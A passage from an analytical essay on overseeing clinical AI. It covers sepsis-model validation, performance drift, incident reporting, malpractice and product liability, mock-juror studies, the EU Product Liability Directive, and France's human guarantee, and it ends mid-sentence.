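Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they excluded scores produced after clinicians had begun to act on suspected sepsis. The new version therefore seems to have corrected much of the original fault.

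False alarms remain common. The table converts the results to 1,000 visits, using the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

| Health system | Threshold score | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 41 | 25 | 16 | 165 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
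| MetroHealth | 35 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 40 |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Each hospital therefore needs to validate the model locally, even when it has done well elsewhere. The table also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria in that period, before the model could produce a usable score.

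Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software scored patients on 198,494 visits in 2024 without showing the scores to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 under one designed for public health statistics. At a threshold that caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, about one alert in nine was correct. Because a vendor can accurately quote quite different figures for the same product, a hospital has to ask which definition was used.

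In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original version of the model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

### Who was supervising?

Epic had tested its model, but against a definition of sepsis that hid the main fault. Its customers were in the best position to find it because they had both the model's scores and the patients' records. Few seem to have looked, and Wong and colleagues write in their 2026 study that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them. Michigan looked because it had researchers with the skills and interest to do so.

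Clinicians could dismiss a false alarm, but for the 47 patients in every 1,000 whom the model missed, they had no alert to disagree with. The radiologist in the nodule case at least received a low rating that she could compare with the scan, whereas a nurse who gets no alert may not even think of the sepsis model as having made a judgement.

A regulator could have required independent evidence before sale if it had treated the alert as a medical device rather than exempt decision support. Singh called for more regulatory oversight and for open models that outsiders can easily test and hospitals can turn off if they prove useless.

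It was also unclear who chose the threshold. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but causes more false alarms, and no calculation can determine how many false alarms a caught case is worth. Michigan's threshold was within the range that Epic suggested, so Epic could say that the hospital chose it, and the hospital could say that it followed Epic's advice. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) calls this an "unclaimed decision", a consequential choice that nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying to the people it affects. The situation is similar to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a weapon whose programmers and commanders each left part of the responsibility to the other.

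Liu and Liu want hospitals to agree in advance on conditions that trigger a review, and to name someone outside the team running the software who can invoke them. For a sepsis alert, the condition might be that the model missed more than half of all cases in any three-month period. The proposal has not been tested in a trial, but the original model would have met that condition at Michigan almost immediately.

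### Performance drift

A model that passes a local test can still become less accurate as conditions change, which is called performance drift. Patients get older, laboratories change their equipment and doctors adopt new treatments. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* therefore compares models to products with an expiry date that is usually unstated. A hospital that opened a cancer ward might find that its sepsis model had become less accurate, since the original model did worse where there were more cancer patients. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift, but they followed the model for less than six months.

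To notice drift, someone has to keep comparing predictions with outcomes, which can take a long time to arrive. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

A harder problem is that a useful model changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of them will develop a complication unless someone treats them. Another 20 patients who were not flagged will also develop it. The model catches 50 of the 70 cases, or 71%, and half its alerts are right. Clinicians respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of the 50 complications. The records then show only 20 complications among the flagged patients and 20 among the rest, so the model appears to have caught 20 of 40 cases, with only one alert in five correct. The model has not changed,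 but a hospital that relied on these figures might switch off software that had helped protect 30 people.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. Let A be an alert and D the complication, and let CE be the change that the model caused in the overall rate of complications. The share of alerts that would have been right if nobody had acted on them is

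P(D | A) − CE / P(A).

In the example, the model flagged 10% of patients, 20% of flagged patients had the complication, and the model lowered the overall rate by 3 percentage points. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.50, which is correct.

CE is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without the alerts. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how many more patients received treatment after the hospital began using the model and how much the treatment helps. Their method works only if the hospital has accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, which it cannot verify. Ansari and colleagues have tested the method only in simulations, and it handles one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes.

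A hospital could instead hide the scores for a random sample of patients and track how those patients fare. That would give accurate figures, but once clinicians rely on a model, hiding its warnings may endanger the patients in the sample. Tracking deaths or complications across the whole hospital avoids that risk, but their rates can change for reasons unrelated to the software.

With sepsis, the error can also go the other way, because under Sepsis-3 a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a clinician orders both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them for someone who doesn't have sepsis, and the patient may then enter the records as a correct prediction. If the doctor and the model both miss a case and nobody treats it, the records show no sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems in the 2026 study. They found that sepsis rates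 stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which suggests it did not greatly change whom doctors treated. But each site had already been using alerts from the old version, so the rates before the switch weren't free of the software's influence either.

### Incident reports and recalls

Regulators mostly learn about faults from reports of things that went wrong. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined such reports to the FDA. The most striking concerned the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years the system was on the market before the company Acclarent added AI in 2021. Between then and November 2025, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least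 ten people were injured in that period, according to the reports, most of them allegedly after the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments.

These numbers are a reason to investigate, but they don't show that the AI caused the injuries. Nobody can calculate whether the risk rose without knowing how many operations were done before and after the change. The reports are unconfirmed, and the FDA warns that they often lack detail and that several may describe the same incident. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

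Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest may have been unrelated to AI, or the people who filed them may have been unable to tell whether AI was involved. Another 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event. The company has the data needed to settle such questions, but its interest in the answer could bias its review.

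Recalls are better evidence of a fault, because someone has decided that the product needs correcting. In a 2025 research letter that Reuters describes, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Early recalls suggest that the reviews before sale missed problems, although they also mean that somebody found them fairly quickly.

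Neither system is good at detecting a fault like the one in Epic's model. When a surgeon's instrument punctures a skull, everyone in the room knows something has gone wrong, but a patient whose sepsis goes unflagged looks like any other patient with sepsis, so her doctors have little reason to report the software. A single missed case also doesn't show that the model is faulty, since every model misses some. The fault could be found only by deliberately counting missed cases across thousands of records.

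The FDA has also lost some of the people who could follow up on such reports. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main unit for testing these devices left or lost their jobs in 2025. The government's health department says the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

### Asking hospitals to do the monitoring

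In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance that gives much of this work to hospitals. Harvard Law School professor Glenn Cohen discusses the guidance in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* Under the guidance, hospitals should test AI tools and keep monitoring them for accuracy, errors, harm to patients and bias, with more frequent monitoring where the risk is greater. Where appropriate, they should also tell patients when AI directly affects their care.

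The guidance is not yet a condition of accreditation. Cohen thinks it may become one, which would give it considerable force, because in almost every state a hospital needs the Joint Commission's accreditation to bill Medicare and Medicaid.

His main objection is cost. People at large hospital systems have told him that properly vetting a complex new algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Most American hospitals are small community hospitals that cannot pay this for each product. If they followed the guidance, they might have to do without AI, even though hospitals with few specialists may have the most to gain from it.

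Money would not solve the whole problem, because small hospitals also have few cases. Two small rural hospitals in Mass General Brigham, classed as critical access hospitals, had only 19 sepsis cases between them in more than five months under the Medicare definition. The model's estimated precision there (roughly the share of alerts that are right, averaged over all thresholds) was 10%, with a confidence interval from 4% to 24%. Only severe drift would be detectable in figures this imprecise.

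Cohen would prefer more central testing and more sharing of results. The Biden administration had planned "assurance labs", private organisations that would vet algorithms to agreed standards, but the Trump administration has signalled that it dislikes the approach. Such a laboratory could have discovered in 2018 that Epic was using a poor definition of sepsis, which would have benefited every hospital, but it could not have determined that the threshold should be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Small hospitals could perhaps leave the expensive study to a laboratory and pool their cases with similar hospitals to choose a threshold and watch for drift.

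### Learning from patients already exposed

The Epic case is a good argument for continuous oversight. Certifying the model on Epic's original tests would have confirmed the wrong figures. Data from real use exposed the fault, and a better version followed. Evidence gathered before sale is also often limited. Liu and Liu cite an examination of 903 AI devices on the FDA's list, which found reported clinical performance studies for 505 and randomised ones for only 12.

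But when a fault is found after deployment, patients have already been exposed to it. At Michigan, the model missed 1,709 cases of sepsis in less than a year. Doctors recognised many of these cases themselves, and the study did not estimate how many patients, if any, were harmed. Other hospitals kept using the model during the twenty months between the end of the study period and the study's publication, and many continued long afterwards.

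A silent test like the one at Mass General Brigham avoids much of this. It uses the hospital's own patients and records, but nobody acts on the scores, so they cannot mislead anyone or alter the outcomes used to judge the model. However, the test has to happen before clinicians rely on the model. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side in their 2026 study, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care.

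## Liability after harm: malpractice, defective products and mock juries

A hospital can correct faulty software for future patients, but patients already harmed can sue the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer for compensation. Each claim requires different proof, and the claim against the clinician is often the easiest to bring, even though the clinician usually had the least control over the software.

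### What a patient has to prove

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) sets out the elements of a malpractice claim, which are broadly the same in the United States and Germany. The clinician must have owed the patient a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. A clinician breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances.

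In the case of the woman whose lung cancer was missed, the court would have to decide whether a competent radiologist who saw the same scan would have ordered another. In the United States, each side hires its own medical experts, and a jury usually decides whom to believe. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

The claim can fail on causation even if the radiologist was careless. In an American court, the patient normally has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose treatment cures 80% of cancers like hers if it starts at once, but only 45% after an eighteen-month delay. Of 100 women who wait, 55 die, but 20 of them would have died even with prompt treatment. The delay caused the other 35 deaths, so if the patient dies, it probably caused hers. But if prompt treatment cures only 60%, the delay caused only 15 of the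 55 deaths, and her family would probably lose.

A hospital is liable for the negligence of a radiologist it employs, which lawyers call vicarious liability. But many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors. To hold the hospital liable for a contractor's negligence, the patient may have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own and that the patient relied on this.

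The hospital can also be negligent, for instance by failing to train staff or by writing an unsafe rule. A negligence claim looks promising in the nodule case, because the hospital decided that a low rating meant no follow-up. It is less clear whether a hospital must investigate the products it buys, a question the New Mexico Court of Appeals left open in *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants. Such a duty might be expensive and merely duplicate the FDA's work with far less data. The same objection applies to a small hospital testing software on a few dozen scans.

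A patient can sue a manufacturer for negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, or under strict product liability, which requires proof of a defect. American law recognises defects in a product's design, manufacture and warnings. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a hospital sends a young man home because an algorithm rates his blood tests as healthy. He dies of cardiac arrest six weeks later. The algorithm did not take his family history into account. His relatives might call this a design defect, or argue that the manufacturer should have warned the hospital about it. If the instructions did contain a warning, the case against the hospital is stronger.

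American courts have mostly hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software, reasoning that it only advises a doctor, who makes the decision. In a policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI adds that software is hard to fit under rules written for physical goods because it is intangible and opaque (Stanford HAI, 2024).

FDA review can also protect a manufacturer from lawsuits, but only if the device has full approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients cannot bring state-law claims challenging the safety of such a device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed these claims against a device that the FDA had merely cleared, because clearance concerns equivalence to an older product, not safety. Most AI devices on the American market have only clearance, so they faced less demanding review before sale, but patients harmed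 by them have more room to sue.

### When the software departs from standard care

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out how American malpractice law would treat a doctor who receives advice from AI. In their example, a doctor has to choose a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. There are eight scenarios, which differ in whether the AI recommends the standard dose or a much higher one, whether its advice is right for her, and whether the doctor follows it.

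In four of them, the patient gets the right dose and has no injury to sue over. The table shows the other four.

| The AI recommends | Is it right? | The doctor | The patient gets | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Yes | Rejects the advice | High dose | Probably |
| Standard dose | No | Follows it | Standard dose | Probably not |
| High dose | Yes | Rejects it | Standard dose | Probably not |
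| High dose | No | Follows it | High dose | Probably |

A doctor who gives the standard dose is safe from liability whatever the AI recommended, while one who departs from it takes a legal risk even if the AI recommended doing so. Price and colleagues therefore concluded that the safest way for a doctor to use AI was as "a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes", as quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*.

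AI that confirms standard care can save time and catch mistakes. But AI can improve on standard care only by recommending something else, and then the doctor has a legal reason to ignore it. She may have to pay damages if she accepts a nonstandard high dose to help the patient and it does harm, but the law protects her if she rejects one that would have saved the patient's life.

The analysis simplifies a great deal, since doctors rarely choose between one right and one wrong option, but it helps with the nodule case. The radiologist has a good defence if guidelines did not call for another scan of so small a nodule. If they did, the low rating does not excuse the failure to order one.

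### If using AI becomes the standard

The standard of care depends on what competent doctors do, so it can change as they adopt AI. It will probably change faster in some specialties than in others, and courts are likely to look at professional guidelines and FDA decisions as evidence. A doctor might then have a defence for following an AI's wrong advice to give a high dose, and might be liable for rejecting its advice when it was right.

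Price and colleagues expect doctors to be able to use reliance on AI as a defence well before they become liable for not relying on it, according to a passage quoted by HealthExec, a trade news site. One reason is that courts often protect doctors who follow a practice accepted by a respectable minority of the profession. This rule may protect doctors who rely on AI while few others do, and may later protect those who don't rely on it once most do.

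Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau fear that if the law eventually required doctors to follow AI, doctors could lose their skills and be unable to intervene when the software became less accurate. The Polish colonoscopy study gives this fear some preliminary support. The protection for minority practices would slow the loss of skills, because some doctors could go on working without AI.

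Legal responsibility is also hard to assign when software is better than doctors on average. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that responsibility should depend on whether institutions have validated the software and can explain it, not on statistical performance alone. Otherwise, good overall results could hide harm to minority groups.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients with lung cancer belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority. The software misses 4% of cancers in the majority and 30% in the minority, 66 in all. Radiologists miss 10% in both groups, 100 in all. If doctors had to follow whichever was more accurate overall, they would catch 54 more cancers in the majority but miss 20 more in the minority. A radiologist who knew these figures and overruled the software for a minority patient would be practising good medicine, and this should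 not count as negligence in law.

### Mock jurors and the chemotherapy dose

Courts have decided few cases that could test these predictions. Stanford HAI found 51 cases about physical injuries from AI or other software, and described the case law as sparse. Some involved software for managing care or resources, some involved software that doctors used in making decisions, and others involved software inside medical devices. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and the rest take years. Researchers have therefore written hypothetical cases and asked members of the public to judge them.

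In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) based an experiment on the ovarian cancer example. In March 2020, about 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions. The AI recommended either 900 or 4,500 milligrams every three weeks, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests less risk of liability. Tobia and colleagues excluded participants who failed comprehension checks and analysed the remaining 1,356 answers.

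Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians from four German university hospitals. The physicians stood in for the experts whom German courts appoint.

| Advice and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
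| Standard care, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard care, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard care, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, but its confidence intervals show which figure is right.)

In the 2020 experiment, participants scored a doctor who gave standard care against the AI's advice more than a point lower than one who gave it on the AI's advice. Price and colleagues had thought courts would treat these two doctors the same. Participants even scored the first doctor slightly lower than one who gave a harmful non-standard dose because the AI recommended it. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people consider both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor followed the AI, and that malpractice law may encourage doctors to use AI rather than deter them.

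The later results support a more modest version of this. Every group thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it, but the difference among Americans fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. Accepting and rejecting non-standard advice received similar ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues think the German physicians followed the same pattern as the Americans. However, the physicians rated accepting standard and non-standard advice equally highly, so they may simply have thought that doctors should follow the AI, though the sample was too small to tell.

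Unlike jurors in a real trial, participants in both experiments heard no expert testimony, did not discuss the case with each other, and rated a decision instead of giving a verdict. Neither experiment included a doctor who worked without AI, so they don't show whether using AI lowers a doctor's risk of liability.

### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

A study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI* included that comparison, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The participants, 1,334 American adults according to 2 Minute Medicine, judged radiologists who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI had found the problem,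 and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. Four of the results for the brain bleed follow.

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong | One-third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

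An AI that agreed with the radiologist gave her little or no protection. If the groups were of similar size, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance. But an AI that had found the bleed made her position much worse, an effect Bernstein calls an "AI penalty".

Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right. Participants were more sympathetic to the radiologist once they knew that the AI made mistakes, including when she had contradicted it. When a clinician dismisses an AI's alarm, the relevant figure is the false discovery rate, the share of its alarms that are false. If most of a sepsis model's alerts are false, as at Mass General Brigham, a nurse who dismisses one after examining the patient may have acted sensibly even if the patient turns out to have sepsis. Jurors can consider this only if somebody has measured the rate, which is another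 reason for hospitals to test their software locally.

### The incentive to agree with an alarm

These verdicts give radiologists a reason to defer to the software when it flags a finding. Suppose a radiologist would normally dismiss 100 nodules that the software rates as high risk, and two of them are cancers. If she dismisses all 100, two patients may sue her and show the jury that the software had flagged their nodules. If she orders more tests for everyone, 98 patients will undergo them unnecessarily, but few will be injured badly enough to sue.

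Grayson Baird, a co-author of the *NEJM AI* study, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the radiologist's caution causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises healthcare costs for everyone.

Deferring to the software may also save lives if its alarms are usually right. But radiologists face legal pressure to defer even if they aren't, and that pressure adds to automation bias. Fear of a lawsuit could make even experienced mammogram readers less willing to dismiss false alarms. It would do less to help them find cancers the software misses, because a radiologist who agrees with the software that a mammogram is clear faces no extra penalty.

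Reading each scan before seeing the AI's result, as well as after, might reduce the pressure. Penn State's article describes a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed although the AI had flagged the scan. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. The share fell to 53% if she had also read it beforehand.

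That is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier study when the radiologist worked without AI, so reading the scan first may remove most of the penalty. But the extra reading takes time, which hospitals often buy AI to save. The radiologist would also need a record that she read the scan before opening the AI's result, and that record would not show how carefully she looked.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

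The EU has made it easier to sue manufacturers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

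Software now counts as a product however the company supplies it, including over the internet. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that providers of AI systems under the AI Act count as manufacturers. A hospital does not normally count as a manufacturer. However, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market counts as one. A hospital group that altered its lung software and supplied it to other hospitals could therefore be liable as a manufacturer.

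A patient usually can't inspect how the product works, so the Directive helps her get evidence. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Cutajar (2026) notes in *Defective By Design* that courts can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. Courts can protect trade secrets by redacting documents or limiting who attends a hearing. The woman with the nodule could ask for the software's test results on small nodules and for complaints from other hospitals.

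The court must presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements that are meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

A court must also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the patient has shown that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

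The presumption about safety requirements links liability to the rules on review before use. If the developer had broken the AI Act's rule on human oversight, the woman could argue that the court must presume a defect. But that rule doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and older software may stay exempt after that. Until then, she would have to point to a breach of other safety requirements, such as those for medical devices. Each postponement of the AI Act therefore makes it harder for patients to sue.

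She would still have to show that the software was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Nobody can expect software to recognise every cancer, and if the developer disclosed that it misses one cancer in twenty, a single wrong rating proves little. She would have a better case if the software missed far more cancers than the developer claimed, or regularly missed nodules next to blood vessels.

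The developer might also blame the radiologist, who had the scan in front of her. This defence works only if the rating made no difference. The woman could argue that a correct rating would have led to another scan, since under the hospital's rule only low-risk patients went without one. If both the defect and the radiologist's mistake contributed to the harm, the developer owes the woman full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of it from the hospital.

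### Responsibility for updates

Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. The new Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The defect test also takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale.

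A developer that leaves a fault uncorrected may have to pay the patients it harms, which partly offsets the AI Act's incentive to leave old designs unchanged. But the pressure to correct faults is weaker for products sold before 9 December 2026. The old liability rules cover these products, and a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new rules, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

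Manufacturers can also still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time, although countries may restrict this defence. A developer might argue, much as Matthias did, that no one could have foreseen how its network would fail. That argument should be hard to maintain if testing on more patients would have revealed the problem.

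Patients have three years to sue after they learn of the damage and its cause. The general limit is ten years, or 25 for injuries that take a long time to appear. A woman who finds out after eighteen months that software rated her nodule would therefore still have time to sue.

### National laws and the abandoned directive

The Directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were slow to adopt them. In June 2026, ten countries had published drafts and only Hungary had passed a law, according to the same Mondaq article. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, although Matheson reports that the responsible department expected to meet the deadline. Patients generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a late law can leave them with the old rules. Courts must interpret those rules in line with the Directive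 as far as possible.

The reform mainly helps patients who sue manufacturers. In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to ease claims that depend on proving fault, which could have included claims against hospitals. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, reports that the Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, during a wider reconsideration of over-regulation. A patient who thinks a hospital misused software that works properly still has to rely on national negligence law.

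Britain may follow the EU in treating software and AI systems as products, as its Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and a final report is due late that year. Parliament would then have to change the law.

### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

In Britain, the clinician is for now the easiest target for a claim when clinical AI harms a patient. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares her to a heat sink, a component that absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. She absorbs liability for the AI's recommendation, although she had no part in designing the system and may not understand how it works.

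Guidance from the National Health Service in England requires a health professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. A patient who sues the developer instead has to find and prove a defect in opaque software, which requires expensive experts. British product liability law also seems not to cover software sold without hardware. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the doctor's employer has the money to pay.

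In such cases, the hospital pays because the doctor was at fault, so she is still blamed. Lawton and colleagues describe doctors as possible "second victims" of a medical error, who may suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. Doctors often cope by learning from what went wrong, which is difficult if nobody can explain the AI's advice, and some may decide to switch the AI off.

The mock-juror experiments only partly support this. Participants were fairly lenient towards doctors who followed wrong advice, and they blamed radiologists most for rejecting advice that was right. But half of them found against a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had also missed. None of the experiments had participants divide the blame between a doctor and a developer, so the results don't show whether people would hold the developer responsible if they could.

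Lawton and colleagues propose that software predict the results of each treatment instead of recommending one. In their example, a diabetes program predicts the patient's blood results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, rather than recommending insulin, and the doctor and patient discuss the options. The doctor then makes a decision she understands, so it is fairer to hold her liable for it. The developer would remain liable for wrong predictions under a reformed product law. This approach suits decisions that depend on a patient's preferences, but it would help less with the nodule, where the radiologist needed to know whether it was cancer. A doctor is also no better able to notice a wrong risk prediction than a wrong recommendation.

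### Spreading the cost

Other proposals would change who pays for harm rather than change the software. Under enterprise liability, the hospital would be liable for harm from the care it organises, without a finding that a particular doctor was at fault. Liability would then fall on the organisation that controls the software, the reading pace and the rule on follow-up. The proposal by Abulibdeh and colleagues has a similar aim.

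A rule that made hospitals pay for every injury in care involving AI could discourage them from using good software. Suppose missed findings injure 100 patients a year, and the hospital pays for 50 of them while the doctors' insurers pay for the rest. Under that rule, software that reduced the number to 40 would still save the hospital money. Software that reduced it to 60 would spare 40 patients, but the hospital would pay for ten more injuries than before. Making hospitals liable for injuries in all care, with or without AI, would avoid this.

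Insurance can spread the cost of compensation between clinicians and developers. Lawton and colleagues discuss Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham's proposal that both pay risk-based premiums into a pool that compensates patients. An insurer could refuse to cover unvalidated software, which would add a private check before use. But insurers need data on how often software harms patients, and such data are scarce because courts have decided few cases and many errors go unnoticed.

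A no-fault fund, such as the shared fund Bleher and Braun propose, would compensate patients without proof of negligence or a defect. The woman with the nodule would not have to find out which of four parties was at fault, although someone would still have to decide whether the delay had made her illness worse. But a developer or hospital that no longer fears a lawsuit has less reason to be careful. The fund could reduce this problem by charging more to those whose products or departments cause more claims. Claims from many hospitals might also reveal a fault that no single hospital could detect. The woman would still need a separate right to an explanation, because the fund would provide only money.

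Vendors and hospitals divide the cost of claims by contract. A vendor may require the hospital to cover any claims against the vendor, or bar a clinician from recovering part of what she has paid. In a *Guardian* report summarised by Patient Safety Learning, Glenn Cohen warns that such agreements, and defendants who blame each other, can complicate a patient's lawsuit. Under the EU's new Directive, a contract cannot limit what the manufacturer owes an injured patient, but companies can still agree among themselves who bears the cost.

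A hospital with enough bargaining power should ask the vendor to pay for harm caused by defects, and to provide test results and records if a patient sues. The records also matter to the hospital's own defence. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controls. A hospital that cannot show what the software displayed, or when the radiologist saw it, may therefore lose a case it could have won. Vendors have less reason to resist such terms if they are confident in their product, and some developers of autonomous systems accept liability for errors.

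## The French human guarantee: supervision both before and after use

A lawsuit comes after the harm, and a clinician who checks outputs sees one patient at a time. The French "human guarantee" (*garantie humaine*) is an attempt to supervise clinical AI at other times and with more people. Clinicians and patients examine an algorithm at set points during its development and once it is in use, but they don't approve every output. For the lung software, they might examine the choice of the score below which a nodule counts as low risk and, every three months, review nodules that received a low rating.

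The human guarantee means only that people will supervise the algorithm. The name is slightly misleading, because a guarantee on a washing machine entitles the buyer to a repair or refund, whereas the human guarantee neither ensures a correct rating nor provides compensation for a wrong one.

### From the ethics committee to the World Health Organization

The idea came out of preparations for revising French bioethics law. In 2018, the national ethics committee examined digital technology in health. Its report covered familiar risks, such as breaches of medical confidentiality and growing inequality, but the committee also treated insufficient use of digital technology as an existing ethical problem. This may be why the proposal was to supervise algorithms rather than restrict them.

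The idea of human oversight predates the French proposal. Article 36 demanded meaningful human control of weapons in 2013, and the GDPR, adopted in 2016, already let people demand human intervention in some automated decisions. *Applying artificial intelligence to rare diseases*, a medical literature review, therefore gives the French group Ethik-IA too much credit in saying that it first proposed, during this revision, the concept of human oversight now in the EU AI Act. The French proposal was more distinctive in giving patients a part in supervising the algorithm itself.

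The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the idea as "human warranty" in its guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health. According to Alzheimer Europe's *WHO launches global report on AI and health* (2021), the WHO launched the guidance on 28 June 2021 after 18 months of consultation and named the difficulty of assigning responsibility for decisions made with AI as one of the main challenges. France enacted its own law five weeks later.

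### What the 2021 law requires

Article 17 of the *Loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021 relative à la bioéthique* added Article L. 4001-3 to the Public Health Code. It covers medical devices that contain an algorithm trained on "massive data". The final text from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, has four parts:

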